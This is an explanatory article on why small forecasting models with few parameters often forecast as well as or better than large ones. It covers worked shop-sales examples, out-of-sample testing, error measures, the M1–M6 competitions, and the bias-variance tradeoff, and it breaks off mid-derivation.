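# Why small forecasting models often beat large ones

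## What makes a forecasting model small, and how is its accuracy tested?

Forecasting means predicting the future value of a quantity, such as next month's sales, next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's demand for electricity. Most numerical forecasts start from a time series, a record of the same quantity at regular intervals, and feed it into a model. A model is a formula that turns the data available today into a number for a later date. Nearly every such formula contains parameters, which are constants that theory does not supply. Choosing their values is called estimation, and forecasters usually pick the values that would have made the formula's errors on past data as small as possible.

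Forecasting models differ enormously in how many parameters they use. *The Virtue of Complexity*, by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, cites neural networks for predicting stock returns that have more than 30,000. Exponential smoothing, a standard method in inventory control, has two. Larger models can represent more patterns, but they have often failed to forecast better than smaller ones, both in open competitions and in economics. Forecasters have argued about the reasons for decades, partly because they have not always defined a small model or tested accuracy in the same way.

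### Four models of one series

Suppose a shop has 36 months of sales figures, ending in December. It sold 124, 131, 127 and 133 units in the last four months, and the owner wants a sales forecast for January.

The naive forecast is the last observed value, 133. If sales follow a yearly pattern, the forecaster instead uses the value from the same month a year earlier, in this case last January's. Neither method has any parameters to estimate.

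Exponential smoothing starts from the previous forecast and moves it part of the way towards what actually happened:

ŷₜ₊₁ = α yₜ + (1 − α) ŷₜ

Here yₜ is the latest observed value, ŷₜ is the earlier forecast of that value, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.3 and the forecast for December was 128, as in a worked example in *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*. The actual December value was 5 units higher, so the January forecast rises by 0.3 × 5, to 129.5. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the forecast is a weighted average of all past values. The value j months before the latest one has a weight of α(1 − α)ʲ, according to Weisstein's *Exponential Smoothing*. When α is 0.3, the weights are 0.30, 0.21, 0.147 and so on. The method requires estimating two numbers from the data, α and a starting level. In an example from *Forecasting in R*, slides by the statistician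 Rob Hyndman, a least-squares fit to oil production from 1996 onwards gives an α of 0.83 and a starting level of about 447, so the latest observation gets 83% of the weight.

ARIMA models are a family that forecasts a series from its own past values and its own past errors. The letters stand for autoregressive (the past values), integrated (the forecaster may first replace the series by its month-to-month changes) and moving average (the past errors). A small member of the family has one term of each kind and a constant:

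ŷₜ₊₁ = c + φ yₜ − θ eₜ

where eₜ is the latest forecast error. If estimation gives c = 26, φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.3, and the December error was again 5, the January forecast is 26 + 106.4 − 1.5 = 130.9. That makes three estimated parameters. The families overlap, incidentally. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Single Exponential Smoothing* describes software that finds the best α by fitting an ARIMA model with a single moving-average term to the month-to-month changes.

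Finally, the owner could run a regression on twenty predictors, all known by the end of December. Eleven indicate the month of the year, and the other nine include price, advertising and temperature. To get the forecast, the owner multiplies each predictor by its coefficient and adds the products to a constant. The result might be 138.

| Method | What the data must supply | Estimated parameters | January forecast |
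|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | nothing | 0 | 133 |
| Exponential smoothing | α, starting level | 2 | 129.5 |
| Small ARIMA | c, φ, θ | 3 | 130.9 |
| Regression, twenty predictors | constant, twenty coefficients | 21 | 138 |

With 36 months of data, the ARIMA model has twelve observations for each parameter, while the regression, with its twenty-one coefficients, has fewer than two. A model's size is therefore relative to the amount of data, and the same regression would be small if it had 36,000 months to learn from. Each estimate from limited data differs somewhat from its best value, and this estimation error carries over into the forecast.

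The count in the table slightly simplifies what forecasters do in practice. A forecaster who also wants a range around the forecast has to estimate the spread of the errors. One who sets α to 0.3 out of habit estimates one number fewer. A forecaster who tries hundreds of formulas and keeps the best has also used the data to choose the formula, and the count leaves out that choice even if the formula has only three coefficients.

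### Three meanings of "simple"

Much of the literature is about whether *simple* methods forecast well. A method can be simple in at least three ways. It can have few estimated parameters, be easy for its users to understand, or need little computation to run.

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, define a simple method as one that its users can understand. They test this by asking users whether they can explain the method, how the model represents prior knowledge, how its parts relate to one another and how the forecast would help them decide. Under this definition, complexity does not depend on the number of variables or the effort of building the model. Their review found that complexity raised forecast error by 27 percent on average across 25 papers, but this figure compares methods users can follow with methods they cannot, and does not directly compare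 small models with large ones. When Green and Armstrong circulated a draft and asked for contrary evidence, most of the studies they received treated complexity as the number of variables in a model, which suggests that researchers use the term in different ways.

The number of parameters in a forecasting method doesn't determine how easy it is to understand. A shop owner can fairly easily follow how the first three January forecasts are averaged to get 131.1, once someone has explained the models behind them. But that average combines three models with five estimated parameters, and it may be accurate for different reasons than a single small model is. The ARIMA model has only three parameters, yet few shop owners could say what θ does.

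Forecasting models also differ in how much computation they need. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, reran a neural network named Autoformer that needed either hours on an ordinary processor or a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A naive forecast of the same data needs practically no computation. The difference matters a good deal to a retailer with a million products, but the amount of computation does not directly affect accuracy.

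A small, or parsimonious, forecasting model has few parameters estimated from the data at hand. Size here means parameter count because that property bears most directly on why a larger model might forecast worse: each estimated parameter adds a source of estimation error.

### Fit and out-of-sample accuracy

A model's fit is how closely it matches the data used to estimate its parameters. Fit is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy, and it makes large models look better than they are. Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression can never worsen the fit, even if the predictor is a column of random numbers, and a regression with 36 coefficients could match the shop's 36 months of data exactly.

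Green and Armstrong describe a 1983 demonstration in which Peach and Webb picked economic series at random from a large American data bank and built models that each used three series to explain a fourth. They estimated 50 such models in each of three standard mathematical forms. The models made no economic sense, but their R², the usual measure of fit, and the statistics for judging individual coefficients were much like those of established models in economics journals. Forecasters call the underlying problem overfitting, which means that a model matches accidents of the sample that will not recur. *Forecasting*, a broad review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), describes exponential smoothing and other simple approaches as less prone to overfitting than more complex methods.

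So forecasters judge a model out of sample, on observations that weren't used to choose or fit it. The simplest way is to hold back the end of the series. The shop owner fits each model to the first 24 months, forecasts the last twelve from that single date, and compares the forecasts with the actual figures. But the result then depends heavily on that date. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a shift in the level of the series can make the poorer model look better. The test also gives very few errors to average, since only one of the twelve forecasts is for exactly one month ahead.

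A rolling-origin test repeats the exercise from successive dates. The owner fits the models to months 1 to 24 and forecasts month 25, then adds month 25 to the data and forecasts month 26, and so on to the end. That gives twelve one-month-ahead forecasts instead of one. At each new date the forecaster may re-estimate the parameters or only feed the new observation into the old formula, and may keep the oldest data or drop it. Tashman, whose review of out-of-sample testing is a standard reference, complained that researchers had not formally analysed these choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate. The choices can change the scores, as can the decision to use a single date or a rolling one. On one monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues measured a typical error of 37.1 for the naive forecast from a single date and 31.2 when the date rolled forward, so a score from one design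 is a poor guide to a score from the other.

The most important rule is that each forecast may use only what was available on its date. This rule is easy to break. In an experiment on an artificial series with no predictable pattern, Hewamalage and colleagues split the series into slow and fast components before forecasting each one. When they repeated the split at every forecast date, the typical error was 5.65, well above the naive forecast's 3.46. Splitting the whole series once at the outset let information from the future into the slow components. The error then fell to 3.12, and the method appeared to beat the naive forecast, which is the best possible for such a series.

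### Why a test needs a benchmark

An error of 3.12 can't be judged by itself, because some series are easy to forecast and others are nearly impossible. It has to be compared with the error of a simple method, the benchmark, on the same data. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step, so the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is the best available in theory. Exchange rates are close to random walks.

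The Autoformer paper reported results on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead and compared the network with other elaborate methods, but not with the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues made that comparison and found the naive forecast more accurate. At 96 days its average absolute error was 0.192, compared with 0.279 for the network. At 720 days the errors were 0.694 and 0.963. Several later papers used the same data in the same way and also left out the naive forecast.

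The benchmark has to suit the series as well. Informer, another neural network, won an outstanding-paper award at a major artificial intelligence conference in 2021 after beating, among others, an ARIMA model on hourly readings from electricity transformers. Such readings have daily and yearly cycles, but that ARIMA model had no seasonal terms. When Hewamalage and colleagues added them, the average squared error dropped from 0.659 to 0.140, about half of Informer's 0.269. This doesn't show that neural networks forecast badly in general, but it does show that beating a poorly chosen benchmark is very weak evidence of accuracy.

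### Measuring the error

Suppose one method's forecasts for three months are off by 2, 3 and 4 units, while another's are exactly right for two months and off by 9 units for the third. The mean absolute error is 3 for both. The mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging, is 9.7 for the first and 27 for the second. Squared error therefore suits a forecaster for whom one large miss is much worse than several small ones. The best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and under absolute error it is the median, which can differ noticeably from the mean when outcomes are lopsided.

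Both measures depend on the units of the series, so neither can be fairly averaged across, say, car sales and interest rates. Percentage errors don't depend on units, but they become very large when the actual value is near zero and are undefined when it is zero.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to get round this. It divides a method's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error that one-step naive forecasts would have made on the past data:

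MASE = (mean of |actual − forecast| over the test period) ÷ (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the past data)

If the shop's sales rose or fell by an average of 4 units a month, the denominator is 4, and a method with a mean absolute error of 3 has a MASE of 0.75. For a seasonal series, the denominator is usually the average absolute difference between each value and the one a full seasonal cycle earlier.

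A MASE below 1 does not prove that a model beat the naive forecast in the test, because the numerator and denominator come from different periods and often from different horizons. Hyndman and Koehler explain that a value of 2 means the test errors were about twice the size of the naive method's one-step errors in the past. If the test looked 18 months ahead, the naive forecast might have done even worse. The naive forecast can also score below 1 itself. Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* shows a method with a mean absolute error of 39.43 on the past data and 29.98 in the test, which gives a MASE of 0.76. Its MASE on the past data is exactly 1, which is what the naive forecast gets by definition, so the method was very probably the naive forecast. The safe way to compare a model with the naive forecast is to compute the MASE of both on the same test.

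### As few parameters as will do

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who popularised ARIMA models in the early 1970s, advised forecasters to use "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations". Kelly and colleagues quote this classic advice on model size but reject it.

A small forecasting model must also be adequate, a condition people tend to forget. *Parsimony, Model Adequacy and Periodic Correlation in Time Series Forecasting* (McLeod, 1993) describes the task as finding the least complex model that takes in all the relevant information and leaves no important pattern in its errors. A model can fail this test by being too small. The statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, applies plain exponential smoothing with α at 0.3 to ten values that climb from 6.4 to 22.4. The method has no term for a trend, so its forecasts are too low from the third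 value onwards, and its forecast for the last value is 15.4.

McLeod's main evidence comes from monthly flow records for thirty rivers, each 37 to 64 years long. The modellers set aside the last three years and forecast them one month at a time. The best forecasts came from a model in which the link between one month's flow and the next varies with the time of year, and each equation uses only as many past months as it needs for an adequate fit. An automatic search through 4,096 possible equations for each calendar month chose larger models of the same type, which forecast very poorly by comparison. A standard seasonal ARIMA model with only two to four coefficients did not do well either, because it assumes that the month-to-month link is the same all year, which is not true of these rivers. The best model was much larger than the ARIMA model, since it includes an average for each of the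 twelve months as well as coefficients for past flows. Even the shortest record provided more than four hundred months of data to fit it, and few economic forecasters have that much.

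## What have the forecasting competitions found?

A forecasting competition tests many methods out of sample on many series. The organisers publish the early part of each series and keep back the end. Entrants forecast the missing values, and the organisers score every forecast on the same measure. Because entrants can't see the answers, they can't pick a model that happens to fit those answers, which makes a competition better evidence than a comparison by the inventor of one of the methods. The best known are the six M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and changing groups of colleagues have organised since 1982.

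### The argument of 1979

The M competitions grew out of a dispute over a comparison of many forecasting methods on 111 series, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 1979. Simple methods forecast more accurately than ARIMA models, which many statisticians then thought the best available. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes from the discussion that followed, some of it hostile. Maurice Priestley argued that each series follows some model, and that a method's accuracy depends on the forecaster's ability to identify that model and fit it correctly. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that properly applied ARIMA models could do worse than so many simple methods, and suspected that Makridakis and Hibon lacked the skill to apply them. Makridakis and Hibon replied to Priestley that "empirical evidence is in disagreement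 with his theoretical arguments".

The critics had reason to be puzzled. Exponential smoothing belongs to the ARIMA family, so a forecaster who can choose any ARIMA model should do at least as well as one who always uses smoothing. Paul Newbold had run into the same puzzle in 1974, when he and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series, and had examined individual series to find the cause. He reported in Armstrong and Lusk's *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (1983) that a few outliers had often led the modeller to pick the wrong ARIMA structure. A forecaster who always uses exponential smoothing can't make that mistake, so the freedom to choose among models was a source of error.

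### M1: the first open competition

Makridakis and Hibon answered the charge of incompetence by letting anyone enter their next test, M1. Published in 1982, it compared 24 methods, counting variations, on 1,001 series from industry, economics and demography. Each series had between 9 and 132 observations, and the forecasts extended up to 18 periods ahead. The most laborious methods were tested on only 111 of the series. The organisers concluded that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. They also found that the ranking of methods changes with the accuracy measure and the forecast horizon, and that averaging the forecasts of several methods works better than using those methods individually.

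The methods' accuracy came mostly from capturing seasonality. To adjust for seasonality, a forecaster divides each value by a typical factor for its month or quarter, then multiplies the forecast by the matching factor. Robert McLaughlin, another of the commentators in Armstrong and Lusk's collection, examined forecasts up to a year ahead for 68 monthly series. The naive forecast without seasonal adjustment had an average error of 20 percent, and the best model reduced that error by 38 percent. But only six of the 15 models he compared beat a naive forecast of the seasonally adjusted data, a benchmark with no parameters except the seasonal factors.

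Green and Armstrong later recalculated the results from the published tables. The two simplest suitable methods, the naive forecast and exponential smoothing, both applied to seasonally adjusted data, had percentage errors averaging 34 percent lower than those of 16 more complex methods. This probably overstates the advantage. Everette Gardner pointed out that a few very large errors distort the mean percentage errors in M1. The average for the 16 complex methods also includes the worst of them.

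Small methods did not always do well either. Gardner rated moving averages, linear regression and a version of exponential smoothing with a curved trend as the worst methods overall, usually less accurate than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Most methods that extended a straight trend overshot at long horizons. A sophisticated method by Rudolf Lewandowski, which usually let the trend flatten out, was one of the best at long horizons.

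The choice of error measure could change which method did better. A complex Bayesian method, designed to avoid large errors, had the lowest mean squared error on the full set of series. But Green and Armstrong found that exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data was 12.4 percent better than the Bayesian method on mean percentage error. Newbold distrusted the squared errors because the organisers had averaged them over series in different units.

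### Can one competition settle the matter?

Newbold also had more fundamental doubts about the competition. For 22 of the 24 approaches, a computer had produced the forecasts with no human involvement, whereas a sensible forecaster first plots the data, looks for outliers and thinks about where the numbers come from. The series were not a random sample from any identifiable population, so formal significance tests had no basis. An average over hundreds of unrelated series offers little guidance to someone with one particular problem. Newbold thought forecasters would learn more from detailed case studies than from further competitions.

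Newbold's objection is much stronger for an economist with a month to work on a single inflation series than for a firm that needs forecasts for thousands of products every week. The firm can't study each series for long, so a contest between automatic methods is close to its real situation.

David Pack, an ARIMA forecaster at Union Carbide, criticised forecasting from a single starting date. He applied one ARIMA model to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers and forecast from seven successive months. For the first year ahead, the mean squared error ranged from 83 to 196 depending on the starting month. For the second year, the largest error was nearly five times the smallest. Much of this variation should average out across a thousand unrelated series, but less of it will if all the series end on the same day, because a surprise such as a heatwave can then affect many of them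 at once.

M2, whose results appeared in 1993, was the only one of the first five M competitions to use more than one starting date, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) note in *The M6 forecasting competition*. It had 29 series, 23 of them from companies. The organisers sent out the data in three batches as time passed, and five expert forecasters could revise their forecasts and use background information. Even so, Green and Armstrong calculate that the experts and two statistical models had larger percentage errors than the simple methods. A seasonally adjusted naive forecast and an average of exponential smoothing methods did 27 percent better than the average of the five experts and two models. The evidence is limited because there were few series and because the organisers had disguised the companies' figures by multiplying them, which may have prevented the experts from using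 what they knew.

### M3 and the Theta method

For M3, Makridakis and Hibon (2000) returned to the design of M1, with 24 methods and 3,003 series, none longer than 126 observations. In *The M3-Competition*, they concluded that the results agreed with those of the earlier competitions. But the gap between simple and complex methods had narrowed. Green and Armstrong calculated that three simple methods had errors only about 1 percent lower than those of 17 complex ones. They suggest that entrants had learned from M1 and stopped submitting the complex methods that failed badly.

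The most accurate method was a new one named Theta, by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos. Hyndman calls its original description highly complicated and confusing, but the steps are short:

1. Remove the seasonal pattern and fit a straight line through the whole series.
2. Build a second series by doubling each value's distance from the line.
3. Forecast the first part by extending the line, and the second series by exponential smoothing.
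4. Average the two forecasts equally and put the seasonal pattern back.

We can use the shop as an example again, assuming its sales have no seasonal pattern. The line through all 36 months rises by 0.6 units a month and reaches 130 in December. Actual December sales were 133, 3 units above the line, so the second series is 136 in December. Extending the line gives 130.6 for January. Exponential smoothing of the second series, with α at 0.3, gives 130.4. The Theta forecast is the average of these, 130.5.

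In 2003 Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that the method comes down to something much simpler. Exponential smoothing is a weighted average, so smoothing the second series gives the same result as smoothing the original series and the line separately, doubling the first and subtracting the second. When the forecaster then averages this with the extended line, the height of the line cancels out and only its slope, b, remains. For a reasonably long series, the forecast h months ahead is

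ŷ = ℓ + (b/2) × (h + (1 − α)/α)

where ℓ is the ordinary exponential smoothing forecast. For the shop, ℓ is 129.5 and b is 0.6, so the January forecast is 129.5 + 0.3 × (1 + 2.33), or 130.5 as before. February's is 130.8 and March's 131.1. The term (1 − α)/α makes up for part of the lag of a smoothed value behind a rising series. After that, the forecast climbs by half the slope of the line each month.

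Forecasters call this exponential smoothing with drift. Theta is not quite equivalent to fitting that model directly, because it fixes the drift at half the slope instead of estimating it from the data. Apart from the seasonal factors, Theta therefore won M3 with only three estimated numbers: α, a starting level and a slope. Halving the slope guards against the overshooting that Gardner saw in M1.

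The commercial program ForecastPro also did extremely well. For each series, it used a statistical criterion to choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. Hyndman says this procedure certainly isn't simple. But the model it chose for any one series was still small.

### Neural networks and M4

M3 had one neural-network entry, and its errors were 3.4 percent larger than those of exponential smoothing with a flattening trend. Sven Crone organised the NN3 competition in 2006 to attract more neural-network entries, using 111 of M3's monthly series. None of the new entries beat the original M3 methods. Green and Armstrong found that a typical method among 22 neural-network methods from NN3 was 4 percent less accurate than the naive forecast. Hyndman thinks the neural networks did poorly because even the longest series, with 126 observations, was too short to fit a good one.

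In 2018 Makridakis and two colleagues compared newer machine-learning methods with eight traditional statistical methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3. Machine-learning methods learn a flexible formula from examples instead of starting from a fixed one. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon. This result fairly represented machine learning applied to one short series at a time, but it soon no longer reflected what the best forecasters could do with machine learning.

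M4 took place the same year, with 100,000 series. According to the University of Nicosia, which organised it, 248 individuals and teams took part and 50 submitted complete forecasts. Eight entries used machine learning, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), and six of these used nothing else. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six beat the benchmark, an equal average of three exponential smoothing methods, and that only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

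The other two machine-learning entries took first and second place. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a hybrid that combined exponential smoothing of each series with a neural network. Its symmetric percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the actual and forecast values, was almost 10 percent below the benchmark's. The second-place entry was a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with a machine-learning algorithm setting the weights. Both entries learned from many series together. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods, which fits the finding from M1 that averaging reduces error.

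The large models won M4, but by less than the winner's 10 percent lead over the benchmark suggests. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the two leading M4 entries as about as accurate as another submission, which took the median of four statistical methods' forecasts. A better combination of small models than the benchmark therefore closed most of the 10 percent gap.

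### Daily and weekly data on Kaggle

Businesses complained that M4 didn't resemble their work. About 95 percent of the series in the M competitions up to that point were monthly, quarterly or yearly, and M4's entrants had no information about prices, promotions or how products and shops were related. Kaggle, an online platform where companies offer prizes for the best predictions, had already run contests with such information. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviewed six of them from 2014 to 2018: four on shop sales, one on restaurant visits and one on Wikipedia page views.

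In all six contests, the winner's error was more than 25 percent below that of the naive or seasonal naive forecast, whichever was better. In two of them, the naive error was more than twice the winner's. These margins are hard to compare with M4's because the benchmark here was weaker. Bojer and Meldgaard left out exponential smoothing, which can't handle the gaps in these data unless they are filled first.

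Results from the oldest contest suggest that a stronger benchmark would have mattered. In 2014 Walmart supplied 143 weeks of sales for 3,331 store-department combinations. The winner first removed noise by using patterns common to the same department in different stores, then applied standard methods such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA. One of the winner's exponential smoothing models would have come first on its own. The third-place entry had an error only 4 percent above the winner's. It took a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year, lined up the holidays, and adjusted for growth and warm days.

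From late 2015, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees dominated the top places. A gradient-boosted model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, fitting each tree to the errors the earlier ones left. These later contests also had much richer data. A 2018 grocery sales contest, for example, had about 210,000 series of up to 1,684 days. But many of the leading entrants never described their methods, so the review can't show how smaller models placed among them.

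### M5: Walmart's daily sales

Makridakis and colleagues moved M5 to Kaggle in 2020. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales at ten Walmart stores from more than five years of daily history. Each of 30,490 series covered one product in one store, and totals by product, department, store and state brought the number of series to 42,840. Entrants could also use prices, holidays and the days when shoppers could spend food benefits. The strongest benchmark fitted an exponential smoothing model to each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals.

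Of the 5,507 teams, 2,666 beat the naive forecast and 1,972 beat the seasonal naive forecast. Only 415, or 7.5 percent, beat exponential smoothing. These results are weak evidence about large models because the organisers didn't know which methods most teams had used. Most teams also made only one submission, so some may not have tried very hard.

Many teams also failed to enter their best forecasts. Each team could submit many sets of forecasts, but only one counted towards the final score. If a team didn't choose one, Kaggle entered the set that had scored best on an earlier 28-day period. Another 257 teams had submitted a set that would have beaten exponential smoothing but were scored on a different one. The organisers think this was probably because scores on the earlier data were misleading. Luck explains part of the number, since the best of twenty attempts, picked after the results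 are known, can beat a benchmark by chance. Still, anyone who picks a model by its past accuracy faces the same problem, and it grows with the number of candidates.

Large models clearly won the top places. The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. Im built 220 gradient-boosted models and forecast each series with an equally weighted average of six of them, for an error 22.4 percent below that of the exponential smoothing benchmark. Four other teams beat the benchmark by more than 20 percent. Almost all the leading methods learned from many series at once, which gave them far more data than a single series contains.

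The size of the margin depended heavily on the scoring. The organisers gave equal weight to twelve levels of aggregation, so the single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores combined. The large models gained most on the totals. Across the 50 best teams, the average improvement over exponential smoothing was 40 percent for total sales and about 23 percent for departments, but about 3 percent for individual products. The runner-up came 48th or 49th among these teams at the product levels.

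| Level | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Winner's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.43 | 0.20 | 53% |
| One product in one store | 0.91 | 0.88 | 3% |

The table uses a version of the MASE with squared errors. The benchmark's figures follow from the percentage comparisons that Makridakis and colleagues published. Many individual products sell only occasionally, so their sales data have long runs of zeros and little pattern for any model to find. A retailer deciding how many units to send to one shop would have lost very little by staying with exponential smoothing.

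Some of the winner's advantage also came from information rather than model size. The exponential smoothing benchmark used only past sales, while all five winning teams used other data such as prices or calendar events. The organisers tested the effect of extra data on two other small benchmarks, versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA that forecast total sales first and then divided them among products. Adding promotions and events reduced the error by about 6 percent for exponential smoothing and 13 percent for ARIMA. A fair test of size alone would have given the small models the same information as the large ones, although one practical advantage of a large model is that it can use a lot of information.

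### M6: shares and funds

M6 began in March 2022 and ran for twelve rounds of four weeks. Teams forecast 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the second fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 0.2, which requires no estimation.

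In M6, 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start forecast better than the benchmark of equal probabilities. Another 25 submitted equal probabilities themselves, so a fairer count is 38 of 138. Only three teams beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds. M6 also had an investment contest, and 11 teams beat the benchmarks in both contests. Among those 11, the largest improvement in forecasting was 2.2 percent.

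The scoring rule helps explain why confident forecasts did so badly. It compares cumulative probabilities with what happened, and lower scores are better. A team that is certain an asset will finish in the top fifth scores 0 if it is right and 0.8 if the asset finishes in the bottom fifth. A team that gives each fifth an equal probability scores 0.24 in both cases and 0.16 on average over all assets. The median team scored 0.162, almost the same as the benchmark, but the mean was 0.179 because some teams did far worse. Even the 38 successful teams were overconfident. When they gave an outcome a probability well above 0.3, it happened much less often than they had predicted.

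### Green and Armstrong's review

The competitions are only part of the evidence on simple methods. Green and Armstrong's review found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers, including studies of judgement, elections and new products. The simple method was more accurate, or about equally accurate, in 81 of the comparisons. Of the 97, 62 were between methods that extend past data into the future, and the simple method was at least about as accurate in 51 of those.

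The review defines a simple method as one that its users understand, so much of its evidence doesn't bear on model size. In one study, people acting out the roles in a conflict predicted its outcome with 47 percent less error than experts in game theory. The review treats this as evidence for simplicity, but neither method is a small or large model in any useful sense. Another study forecast American presidential elections by adding up 27 variables with equal weights, and had 48 percent less error than a typical established model. This method didn't estimate a separate weight for each variable, so it is closer to a small model than the number of variables suggests.

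A few comparisons test size directly. Nikolopoulos and colleagues used data from 34 past broadcasts to forecast television audiences for sporting events. A regression with one explanatory variable had 37 percent less error than two larger regressions on the same data, but the test covered only 12 events.

Green and Armstrong call their assessments "crude" because the studies define simplicity in different ways. They decided which method in each pair was the simple one, and published their ratings so that others could disagree. The researchers who conducted one neural-network study disagreed with how Green and Armstrong interpreted it. Green and Armstrong's average of 27 percent more error for complex methods is therefore only a rough figure. Their review includes M1, M2, M3 and NN3, so it isn't independent of the competitions, and it appeared before M4 and M5.

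### The M competitions compared

| Competition | Series | Entrants | Simple benchmark | Entrants that beat it | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | 24 methods | Seasonally adjusted naive | 6 of 15 on monthly data | No single winner |
| M2 (1993) | 29 | 5 experts, plus statistical methods | Seasonally adjusted naive; average of smoothing methods | – | Simple methods ahead by 27% on average |
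| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | 24 methods | Average of smoothing methods | – | Under 10% |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | 50 complete entries | Average of three smoothing methods | None of 6 pure machine-learning entries | Almost 10% |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | 5,507 teams | Exponential smoothing | 415 (7.5%) | 22.4% |
| M6 (2022–23) | 100 assets | 163 teams | Equal probabilities | 38 (23%) | At most 2.2% among the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks |

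In every competition where the whole field was compared with a simple benchmark, the benchmark beat most entrants. Until M3, the leading methods were small models, averages of them, or programs that chose among them. But a hybrid with a neural network won M4, and averages of gradient-boosted trees won M5. Similar methods had already won Kaggle's contests on daily data.

The data changed at the same time as the winners. No series in M1 or M3 had more than 132 observations, and forecasters usually fitted each one separately. The series in M5 ran for up to 1,900 days, came with data on prices and events, and were similar enough for one model to learn from thousands of them. Plenty of data wasn't enough in M6, where entrants could collect as many years of prices as they liked but fewer than a quarter of them improved on equal probabilities, presumably because past prices are little help in predicting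 which assets will do best in the following month.

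## How can a model that is closer to the truth forecast worse?

Priestley argued in 1979 that accuracy depends on identifying the right model for a series and fitting it correctly. If a forecaster knew every variable that drives a series, the exact form of the equation and the true coefficients, no other model could have a lower expected squared error. But even a forecaster who knows the variables and the equation has to estimate the coefficients from a limited sample, and the errors in those estimates can increase the forecast error more than leaving out some of the variables would.

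### Noise, bias and variance

Write the value to be forecast as y = f + e. Here f is the part that someone with complete knowledge of the process could predict, and e is noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². The forecast ŷ depends on the particular sample the forecaster happened to get. Now imagine that history ran many times over, with the same process but fresh noise, and that the forecaster fitted the same model to each sample. Call the average of all those forecasts m. The error of any single forecast then splits into three parts:

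y − ŷ = e + (f − m) + (m − ŷ)

The new noise e has nothing to do with the past sample, and m − ŷ averages to zero because m is the average forecast. So when we square both sides and average over all the samples, the cross-products disappear:

expected squared error = s² + (f − m)² + average of (ŷ − m)²

A model's expected squared forecast error is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. No forecaster can reduce the noise. Bias is the error that remains on average because the model's form is wrong or too simple, and variance is the error that arises because the estimates depend on the sample. Adding a relevant variable usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the total error can rise or fall.

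*Simplicity in forecasting* (Kolassa, 2016) gives an example small enough to run in a spreadsheet. Kolassa simulated 10,000 monthly series, each two years long. Every series had a base level of 140, noise with a standard deviation of 30, and a mild seasonal pattern that rose from 0 in January to 16 in June and July and fell back to 0 in December. Kolassa fitted two models to the first year of each series and forecast the second. The correct model had the right seasonal shape built in, so Kolassa only had to estimate its level and a multiplier for the shape. The simple model had a level but no seasonality.

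The correct model fitted the first year better than the simple model did. In the second year, its error was no lower in any month and was clearly higher in January, June, July and December.

The seasonal effects average 9.3, so the simple model's January forecasts are 9.3 too high on average, which gives a squared bias of 87. The correct model has no bias, but it has to estimate the seasonal multiplier from only twelve months of noisy data. The multiplier's true value is 1 and the estimate's standard error is about 1.6, so in roughly a quarter of the series the estimate is negative and the forecast reverses the seasonal pattern. Uncertainty about the multiplier adds 219 to the variance of the January forecast, far more than the 87 of squared bias that the correct model avoids. Averaged over the year, the expected squared error is about 1,050 for the correct model and 1,005 for the simple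 one, and 900 of each is noise. With about 30 months of data, the two models would have the same expected error.

The 4 or 5 percent difference is modest, but here the forecaster knew the exact shape of the seasonal pattern, which never happens in practice. Kolassa's examples of weak signals in retailing include weekday patterns in slow-selling products and the effect of weather on one product in one store. The M5 data was mostly like this, and the best teams gained only about 3 percent on individual products.

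### What each coefficient costs

Regression shows how the cost grows with the size of the model. Suppose a series depends on k predictors,

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

and the forecaster estimates all k coefficients by least squares from T observations. To keep the algebra short, let the predictors be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and leave out the constant. The model is correct, so it has no bias, and only the variance needs working out.

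1. With a single predictor, the variance of the estimated coefficient is s² divided by the sum of the squared x values. That sum is about T, so the variance is about s²/T. The exact average is s²/(T − 2), slightly more, because samples in which the predictor happened to move very little give especially poor estimates.
2. With k predictors, least squares can learn about each coefficient only from the movements of its predictor that the other k − 1 predictors don't reproduce. This has the same effect as losing k − 1 observations, so the variance of each coefficient averages s²/(T − k − 1).
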